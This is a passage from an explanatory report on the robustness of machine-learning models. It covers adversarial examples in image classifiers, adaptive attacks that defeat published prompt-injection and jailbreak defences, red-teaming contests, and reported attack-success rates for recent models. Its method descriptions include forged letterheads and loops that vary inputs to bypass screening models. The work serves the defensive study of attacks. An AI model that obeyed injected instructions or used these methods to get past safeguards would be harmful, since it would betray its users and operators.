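The reply runs out when the stated condition fails. Let *A* mean that a summary meets the conditions of the claim, including the limits on the attacker. The overall probability of failure is

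*P*(*A*) · *P*(failure | *A*) + *P*(not *A*) · *P*(failure | not *A*).

Suppose the tool fails once in 10,000 summaries when the conditions hold, the conditions hold for 99% of summaries, and nobody knows what happens in the rest. The hospital then knows only that the overall failure rate is at most about 1%, a hundred times the advertised rate. It can estimate the 99% from its repair records if the conditions concern broken scanners, but it has no such records for attackers, and an attacker who reads the claim can choose a method the claim doesn't cover.

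Stating the conditions is also harder for some systems. Schnitzer and colleagues consider it impractical to measure a system's robustness as a whole, but feasible to measure it against well-defined conditions, such as fog or heavy rain for their train. Weather doesn't adapt to the tests the train has passed. For pictures, engineers can at least limit the size of an alteration. Letters have no equally natural limit, since adding the word "not" can reverse a diagnosis, while a complete rewrite can leave it unchanged. If the hospital's claim covers only known tricks, the next forger can avoid them. If it covers any letter, the hospital can't test it exhaustively and needs a guard that works whatever the letter contains, as the pharmacy comparison does for medicines. For the rest of the summary, the hospital can report which attacks the tool withstood and when, but it can't calculate a probability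 for next year from that record.

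## The case that attacks and ordinary errors share a cause

If the hospital's summariser learned from records in which almost every patient with a letter from the dialysis unit had kidney failure, it may rely on the unit's letterhead more than on what the letters say. It may then leave kidney failure out of a summary when the unit redesigns its stationery, or add kidney failure to a healthy patient's record when a forger copies the old letterhead. The first mistake is an ordinary error and the second is the result of an attack, but both happen because the model learned the same shortcut.

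People who hold the third view think many attacks on learned models work like this. Most of their evidence comes from experiments done between 2013 and 2020 on image classifiers that are now out of date. It is much less clear how far the results apply to language models.

### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. To a computer, a picture *x* is a list of numbers that give the brightness of its pixels. The researchers chose a wrong label *l* and searched for the smallest change *r* that made the classifier *f* give that label:

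minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

with every pixel kept within its normal range. The search only approximated the smallest change, but it succeeded for every picture they tried on every network they studied. One well-known classifier of the time, AlexNet, labelled a whole series of slightly altered pictures "ostrich". The researchers called such a picture an **adversarial example**, a term that now covers any input altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong.

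Random changes did far less damage than deliberate ones. The researchers altered handwritten digits by about 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a small network that read them got every one wrong. Random noise five times as large caused errors on only 5%. Digits altered to fool a slightly larger network also made this one wrong 20.3% of the time, while random noise larger than the alterations caused no errors. Some adversarial examples even fooled networks trained on entirely different data, so the weakness could not be specific to one network.

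Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of unusual inputs that random sampling rarely finds. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of *n* pixels by a small amount *ε*, always in the direction that raises the total, and the weights have an average size of *w*, the total rises by

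*ε* · *w* · *n*.

With 1,000 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01, an attacker can raise the total by 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 0.03. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave enough like linear classifiers for the same trick to work. Their method calculates once which way to nudge each pixel, then nudges them all by the same amount. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, which people could still read easily, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

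### Errors that were already there

Ordinary classifiers may be so easy to fool because attackers are simply finding errors that already exist. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) develops this argument for images with random noise. An earlier version appears in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which proves, for a simple dataset, a bound relating a classifier's error rate to the average distance to its nearest mistake.

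In this argument, each possible picture is a point in a space with one dimension for each number that encodes the picture. The points that the classifier gets wrong form a region called the error set. Adding random noise to many copies of a picture produces points scattered around the original, and the error rate is the share of those points that fall in the error set. An attacker looks for the point in the error set that is closest to the original picture.

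The simplest case is a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, at a distance *d* from the clean picture. Gaussian noise of scale *s* changes each number independently by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push the picture across it. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so this part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, however many dimensions there are. The classifier makes a mistake when this part is larger than *d*, so its error rate is

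*m* = 1 − Φ(*d*/*s*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. Solving for the distance gives

*d* = *s* · Φ⁻¹(1 − *m*).

With *s* = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

The noise as a whole is much longer than that. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the typical length of the noise is *s* times the square root of that count, or about 39. The nearest error is about 170 times closer to the clean picture than a typical noisy copy is. For pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, an example from Ford and colleagues, it is more than 20 times closer. An attacker can use a much smaller change because all of it can go in the one direction that affects the answer, while almost all of the noise's length lies in directions that don't.

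A classifier can correctly classify 99% of very noisy pictures and still misclassify a picture that looks identical to the clean one. Explaining this doesn't require assuming that the errors lie in strange pockets of the input space.

### How well real classifiers fit the formula

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, or ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network was wrong 1% of the time. They then attacked the picture and recorded the distance to the nearest error they could find. Most results were close to what the formula predicts. The largest deviation came from a network trained on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. Its nearest errors were farther away than the formula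 predicts.

With noise of scale 0.08 added to a photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula for a flat boundary gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "poodle" error, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that could use any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, which the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur. The rate of one kind of error can therefore predict roughly how far away the nearest error of that kind is, but an error of another kind may be much closer.

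A theorem limits how far errors can be from noisy copies of a picture, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. If a classifier gets a share *m* of the noisy copies wrong, and *m* is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within *s* · Φ⁻¹(1 − *m*) of an error, where *s* is the scale of the noise. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the theorem allows. For noise of scale 0.6, a classifier would need an error rate below one in 10¹⁵ to keep errors more than 5 away from a typical noisy copy. The theorem covers only distances from noisy pictures, so the argument for clean pictures depends on the measurements.

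*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) also points out a gap in this account. Errors in noise may explain why adversarial examples are so close to ordinary inputs, but not why classifiers make those errors.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that classifiers learn patterns that really do help to identify objects but that a tiny change can reverse. In their terms, a feature is any function *f* that turns a picture into a number. For two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of

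*y* · *f*(*x*)

is positive, which means that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change *δ* to each picture:

min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*).

The dialysis unit's letterhead is useful because it usually indicates the right diagnosis, but it is not robust because anyone can copy it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features.

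To test whether such features exist in real pictures, the researchers built a training set that looks wrong to a person:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They altered each training picture very slightly so that this classifier gave it a chosen wrong label.
3. They recorded the wrong label as if it were correct. A picture that still looked like a cat might now have the label "deer".
4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and labels.
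5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

If the tiny alterations were meaningless, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful. In one version of the experiment, the researchers picked each wrong label at random. In another, they gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on what a person could see in the pictures would learn to give wrong answers.

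| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet (9 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% result is the stronger evidence because a classifier that had learned to recognise cats by their visible shape would have called them deer. The alterations must have contained something that helps to identify real deer.

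The researchers also tried the reverse, rebuilding the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used and then training a new network on them in the ordinary way. Under a weak attack, the new network labelled 48.2% of pictures correctly, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the originals. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was about ten percentage points lower. How easy a model is to attack therefore depends partly on its training data.

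This would explain why the same adversarial example can fool several networks, since networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same fragile features. It would also mean that attacks and some ordinary errors share a cause, because a feature that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change may also disappear from pictures taken in bad weather or with a cheap camera.

Other researchers questioned how much the experiment shows. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that in a random-label experiment where the new classifier was right 88% of the time, at least 23.5 of those percentage points could come from faint traces of ordinary, robust features in the alterations. This objection is weaker against the version with fixed labels, where the robust features of the original picture would lead the new classifier to wrong answers. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly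 Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered pictures with entirely wrong labels, and it too did well on ordinary pictures. This suggests that some of what the new classifier learned may come from the first classifier's pattern of mistakes.

The strongest evidence against a single cause is in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He searched for alterations that would fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These attacks succeeded 99.3% of the time on their target but only 1.7% of the time on a newly trained network, while standard attacks carried over to a new network 82.5% of the time. His alterations also contained nothing useful for a network to learn. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, accuracy on ordinary pictures was 2.8%, compared with 33.2% for standard alterations.

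Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, telling black squares from white ones. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. But 10% of the training labels were wrong, and a network that had learned to reproduce nearly all of these wrong labels failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The weakness came from bad labels and excessive training, which also commonly cause ordinary mistakes.

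Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause. They argued that repairing other defects will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as some attacks use these features. That seems right, but it is a more modest claim than their title suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

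### When one kind of robustness does not bring the other

If attacks and ordinary errors share a cause, a model that resists attacks better should also handle noise, blur and fog better. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one on images corrupted at five levels of severity. The table gives the average accuracy for some of the corruptions.

| Disturbance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
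|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (random grain) | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Changed contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| All disturbances tested | 76.3% | 80.9% |

The overall score improved, but accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 76.6% to 44.2%. A developer who reported only the overall score would hide this serious loss.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for why adversarial training helps networks with grain but makes them worse in fog. Grain affects the fine detail of a picture, while fog and changes in contrast affect broad areas of light and dark. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad areas. The researchers also showed that an ordinary network could label more than half of ImageNet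 pictures correctly using only fine detail that people could barely see.

Their follow-up experiment shows that this explanation is incomplete. They trained a network on random noise with the same mix of fine and broad patterns as fog. This should have prepared it for real fog, but its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for an ordinary network.

Robustness to random disturbances does not reliably protect against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes as large as an attacker's, and it still misclassified at least 86% of adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples reduced that to 17.9%. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise gave moderate protection, but they also found a digit-reading network that resisted small attacks and did worse than an ordinary one in noise, with an accuracy of 78.2% instead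 of 96.9%. It had apparently learned to turn every pixel fully black or fully white, which removes small changes without making the network better at recognising digits.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two kinds of robustness are independent. The results above are consistent with this if it means that neither kind guarantees the other. But the large gains on grain and glass blur are hard to explain if it means that the two are unrelated.

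All of these tests used artificial disturbances. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, also used unmodified photographs from new sources, and compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. More accurate classifiers usually do better on new photographs, so the researchers asked whether each one did better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. They found that robustness to artificial disturbances often brought little or no robustness to new photographs. Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the main thing that helped, but even the best models trained this way beat their predicted accuracy on new photographs by only about one or two percentage points, and some models trained on far more data did no better than predicted.

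Adversarially trained classifiers did have one advantage in a test on neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to a person, where they scored on average 6.7 points higher than their ordinary accuracy would predict. But adversarial training had also lowered that ordinary accuracy. Adversarially trained classifiers built on one common design scored 8.5 points lower on the same test than the same design without the training, so a buyer who saw only the 6.7-point advantage would choose the worse product.

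### Evidence from language models

Even defining a small change is harder with text. Researchers often test language models by rewording a question without changing its meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that all the models it tested were sensitive to prompt changes, and that changes to the text's surface form reduced performance the most. Paraphrases written by another language model reduced it comparatively little and sometimes improved it, perhaps because they put the question into more standard language.

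A model that copes with harmless changes to its input, such as spelling mistakes or paraphrases, will not necessarily resist an attacker. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) treats the two as separate problems. A harmless change leaves the user's task intact, while a planted instruction is meant to replace it with another. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes robustness as a set of related abilities, where progress on one can strengthen or weaken others. Some researchers do apply methods from one problem to the other. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), for example, applies an adversarial framework to paraphrases.

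A direct test of the shared-cause view would measure how much harmless rewording changes the answers of a few dozen language models, and how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds against each one. It would then check whether the models most sensitive to rewording were also the easiest to attack, after controlling for overall ability. Such tests seem to be rare, so the link is still mostly a hypothesis for language models.

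The link may be weaker for prompt injection, because the formula for noise concerns a classifier that misreads a picture, while a model that obeys a planted instruction may have read it correctly. Obeying text in a letter can also cause accidents, as with the consultant's innocent note to a colleague, but a hospital could test thousands of paraphrases without discovering that the model does this.

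### What follows for the requirement

If the shared-cause view were entirely right, a developer could not make a model secure without also fixing its ordinary errors. Improving accuracy in poor conditions would also improve security, and testing a model on noisy inputs would be an easy way to get early warning that it was vulnerable to attack. Ford and colleagues checked several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, and found that none had improved accuracy on noisy inputs.

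Even then, a low rate of accidents would not show that a model was safe from attack. With noise of scale 0.1, the formula puts the nearest error at these distances:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.60 |

Making ordinary errors a hundred times rarer moves the nearest error only 1.6 times farther away. That improvement would be very valuable to a hospital but would barely hinder an attacker. Attacks and ordinary errors could therefore share a cause and still need separate tests.

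The evidence better supports a weaker version, in which only some attacks and some ordinary errors share a cause. A good result on one kind of test therefore can't replace the other kind. If the hospital's developer trains the program that reads scanned letters to resist tampering, someone should retest it on faint faxes, because this sort of training can reduce accuracy when contrast changes, as the image experiments showed.

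The weaker version still gives people who study attacks and people who study accidents a good reason to share findings with each other. When a tester discovers that a copied letterhead makes the tool add kidney failure to a summary, the developer should look for dialysis patients whose letters have a different letterhead, since the tool may be missing their illness. Blocking the forged letter would stop only one attacker, while retraining the model to rely on the letters' contents could help with both later forgeries and the missed patients.

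## What tests against attackers can show

After retraining the summariser, the hospital's developer might send it 500 forged letters and find that none changes a summary. The strength of this evidence depends on who wrote the letters, what they knew about the tool and how long they kept trying. If the developer took the letters from an old collection, a forger who writes a new one may still succeed.

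Resilience to attack is measurable, but only from one side. The harm to plan for is the largest *L*(*x*) over the set *A* of inputs an attacker can send, and testers only ever try a part of *A*. If *T* is the part they tried, then

max *L*(*x*) over *T* ≤ max *L*(*x*) over *A*.

One successful attack proves that the system has a weakness. If every attack fails, the system may have no weakness of that kind, or the testers may have missed it. Testing a random sample of ordinary inputs gives a rate of accidental failures with a known margin of error, but no such margin exists for attacks that nobody has devised yet. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that testers should try as hard as they can to break a defence, and that the most they can report is that they failed to break it.

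### How to run a sound test

Testers start by stating the threat model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the highest, called white-box, the attacker has the whole model and can inspect its internal numbers. At the middle, the attacker can send inputs and see the scores the model gives to each possible answer. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the final answer. A hospital's threat model might be a forger who wants a false entry in the medicine list, knows which product the hospital uses, can post fifteen letters, and never sees a summary.

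The testers then attack with full knowledge of the defence. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers know how a system works, because a design that relies on secrecy stops protecting once it leaks. An adaptive attack on a language model is usually a loop in which a person or a program tries an input, scores the result, and then varies the inputs that worked best.

Results should show how attack success varies with the attacker's effort. An **attack success rate** is the share of attacks that succeed for a stated attacker and number of attempts. Without those two details, the rate means very little. Someone also has to check what counted as a success. Developers often leave this to another model, which can also be fooled, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

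Finally, outsiders should also do red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, because a developer's own staff may share the blind spots of the people who built the defence. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which anyone can attack models whose names it hides. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the version that opened in October 2026 has $300,000 in prizes.

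The results of these tests depend heavily on who does the attacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past the models' safeguards in a November 2026 contest. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but a developer who had picked ten participants at random could still expect about seven of them to find nothing.

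### Image defences that passed their authors' tests

Most of the history of these tests comes from research on image classifiers. Attackers usually follow the gradient, a calculation of how much the classifier's error would grow if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing any errors. For example, if a program rounds off pixel values, a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixels, even though the nearest misclassified picture may be as close as before.

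*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this problem "obfuscated gradients". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the paper's three types. A defence can shatter the gradient, for example by rounding. It can randomise the gradient by adding noise, so that it points in a different direction each time. It can also pass the picture through so many rounds of calculation that the gradient becomes too large or too small to use.

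Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to protect even against a white-box attacker. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks, designed around each of these seven defences, defeated six completely and the seventh partly.

Researchers then began to check new defences for five warning signs of an obfuscated gradient, and a defence that showed none of them looked genuine. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, however, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise and concluded that the five signs do not catch every case. By 2020 most authors also knew that they had to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. That year Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences whose authors had tried to do this, and got past all of them.

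Knowing the rule was evidently not enough. An author who has spent a year on a defence has little reason to try more attacks after three have failed, while someone who wants to publish a successful attack will try thirty.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training survived this scrutiny better than most defences. Madry and colleagues set out the usual objective in 2018:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of loss(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

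Here *θ* stands for the numbers inside the classifier, *x* for a training picture, *y* for its correct label, and *S* for the changes an attacker may make. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is. The developer looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture.

Suppose one version of the program that reads scanned letters misreads 2% of clean scans and 60% after the worst allowed change, while another misreads 8% and 30%. The second version scores better on this objective, although the first scores better on the ordinary training objective.

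For each batch of pictures, training works roughly like this:

1. Add a small random change to each picture.
2. Use the gradient to move the change a little in the direction that raises the loss, and trim it if it exceeds the limit.
3. Repeat the second step several times.
4. Adjust the classifier to do better on the altered pictures.

With ten rounds of search, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. The search also finds only an approximate maximum, so the classifier may still fail on a change that the search missed. Nasr and colleagues think that only this kind of training, which looks for new attacks while the model is learning, has given meaningful robustness, and only against the sort of attack used in training. Training on a fixed list of old attacks has not worked.

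Developers now apply the idea to language models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack other models through self-play, in which programs improve by competing with each other. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, against such an attacker. In one set of tests, OpenAI took half of the attacks from a different attacker that had supplied no training material, which is a sensible way to check whether a model can resist more than the kinds of attack it saw in training.

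### The same history with language models

Most published defences for language models have had weaker tests than the image defences did. Researchers often test them with a fixed set of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that they don't adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, retested twelve defences with attacks that adapt to each defence. Some of these defences address prompt injection, and others address **jailbreaks**, in which the user tries to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden.

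| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the text the model should trust | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds a computer-optimised instruction to refuse harmful requests | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on earlier jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on earlier injections | Every case tested |
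| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on earlier injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A second model screens the text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A second model screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| Data Sentinel | Hides a test question that an injection should disturb | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

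Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of them, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The papers introducing most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The two figures for MELON isolate the effect of knowing the defence, which raised the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points.

More than 500 people took part in an online contest, and collectively their attacks succeeded on every case in a selected set, compared with 69% for an automated search. A developer who tests only with the automated search will therefore miss weaknesses that people can find. Because the comparison is between hundreds of people and one program, it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker.

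These results don't establish that all twelve defences are useless, or which is best. Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences and warn against comparing the numbers. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. A patient seeking stronger painkillers is unlikely to use that much computing power. Nasr and colleagues accept that screening models are cheap and stop some unsophisticated attackers, so the hospital could reasonably install one, as long as nobody relies on it to stop a determined forger.

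### Guarantees from random noise

For some classifiers, mathematics can replace the search for attacks. Randomised smoothing turns a classifier's answer into a vote. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise of scale *s* to each, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose one class wins at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, and *p* is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than

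*R* = *s* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result of the vote. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to each number in the picture.

The same expression gave the distance to the nearest error for a flat boundary. That was an estimate for ordinary classifiers, whose boundaries are not flat, but for the vote it is a guarantee. Changing the picture by a length *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *r*, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can only shift gradually. It shifts fastest when the boundary is flat and lies straight across the direction of the change. Even then, the winning class keeps a share of at least

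Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*s*).

If the noise has scale 0.5 and the classifier assigns 99% of the noisy copies to one class, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or about 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. After a change of length 0.8 to the input, that class would still get at least 77% of the copies. The guarantee stops at 1.16 because the class's share could then fall to one half.

Adding more noise doesn't automatically increase safety. If the developer doubles the noise scale to 1 and 99% of the noisy copies are still assigned to the same class, the radius doubles. But noisier pictures are harder to classify, and if that share drops to 80%, the radius is only 0.84.

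Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so the developer has to estimate *p* from a sample and allow for sampling error. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the true share could be somewhat below 99%. A developer who wants 99.9% confidence can claim only that *p* is at least about 97.6%, which cuts the radius from 1.16 to about 0.99.

The guarantee is narrower than its name implies because it covers only small changes. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet-sized photograph, alters each by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one of the usual 256 brightness levels. Turning a single black pixel white changes three numbers by 1 each, a change of length about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Most stickers, rotations and shadows also fall outside it. According to the survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*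 (2022), ordinary Gaussian smoothing protects equally in all directions, and researchers have developed variants that protect regions of other shapes.

The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a large radius. Cohen and colleagues therefore count the pictures that a classifier labels correctly and with a sufficient radius. On ImageNet, 49% of pictures met both conditions for changes shorter than 0.5, at a time when no other certified method was feasible on pictures of that size. For the remaining 51%, the classifier was wrong or the radius was too small.

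None of this carries over easily to the hospital's letters, which have no natural counterpart to the length of a change.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 10% over 10 attempts, 14% over 15 and 63% over 100. A developer could therefore report the same system as 99% resistant, based on single attempts, or as having a 63% chance of being breached, based on 100 attempts.

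Real attack attempts are seldom independent of one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for the model, which Anthropic released in 2025. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100.

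The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance per attempt on half of all tasks and no chance on the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of tasks, and can never exceed 50%. Success can also rise faster than the rate for one attempt suggests, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Developers should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

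A hospital can partly control *k*, the number of attempts an attacker gets. If a human checks the sender after the first suspicious letter, a forger may get two attempts instead of fifteen. That can reduce the risk as much as a better model would.

### Attack resistance in 2026

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most common outside test uses attacks that people devised in Gray Swan's contests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 such attacks in coding, computer use and other software tools. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan later tested models independently.

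| Source of the figures | Model | Attacks succeeding within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security, quoting Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% (0.2% on one attempt) |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% (0.5% on one attempt) |
| | Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| iAfrica, on Gray Swan's tests | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% |
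| | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice in the table, with 20.0% and 27.0%. The two companies seem to have used different selections of attacks, so a buyer can't conclude that Claude Opus 5 is four times as resistant as GPT-6 Astra. Comparisons within one set are safer. OpenAI cut the rate by about two thirds from one model to the next, and the gap between Google's models and Nvidia's is too wide for the choice of attacks to explain.

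Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. It also reports that Opus 5.5, working as an agent without its usual safeguards, refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model compared. A model can therefore become harder for outsiders to hijack while becoming more willing to help a user who means harm. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, also reports progress against prompt injection for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work.

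OpenAI's own automated attacks produced a more favorable result for GPT-6 Astra, which withstood 99.79% of them, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. These rates are for single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

How often attacks succeed depends on where a model works as well as which model it is. According to figures VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that single attempts in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. The attacks may have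 improved in the meantime, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the newer model was more vulnerable when coding.

The best result so far comes from web browsing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks across 129 test scenarios. Zero successes in 129 random trials would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. That limit applies only to similar scenarios and equally good attackers, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks.

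Gray Swan's shared test has a related weakness. The attacks that OpenAI used date from contests in the first months of 2026, well before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the people who wrote them had probably never practised on it. The attacks are strong, but the set is fixed, and Nasr and colleagues showed that a good score on a fixed set can mean little. An 8.5% success rate is best read as a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve under those conditions.

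### What each view makes of a passed test

People who treat attacks and internal failures separately have the simplest interpretation of attack tests. To them, a passed test shows how certain attackers fared on a particular day, and gives no information about internal failures such as misread dates or invented diagnoses. They also expect the result to become outdated faster than an accident rate, so they would test again as soon as attackers have something new to try.

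On the single-requirement view, the result supports one part of a larger claim about the system. If forgers with fifteen letters changed 2% of summaries in a test, and the pharmacy comparison caught nine in ten of the false medicine entries, about 0.2% of summaries would reach the doctor with a false entry. An engineer would then ask whether a forger could get past the summarizer and the comparison at once, just as two perception systems in a car may fail together.

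The shared-cause view makes a stronger prediction, that a model which passes because it has stopped relying on fragile patterns should also make fewer ordinary mistakes. Randomised smoothing supports this for images, since it converts good performance in random noise into a guarantee against attack, though only for very small changes to the image. A model that passes because a second program screens its inputs is itself unchanged, so it would be no better at handling ordinary problems such as faint faxes.

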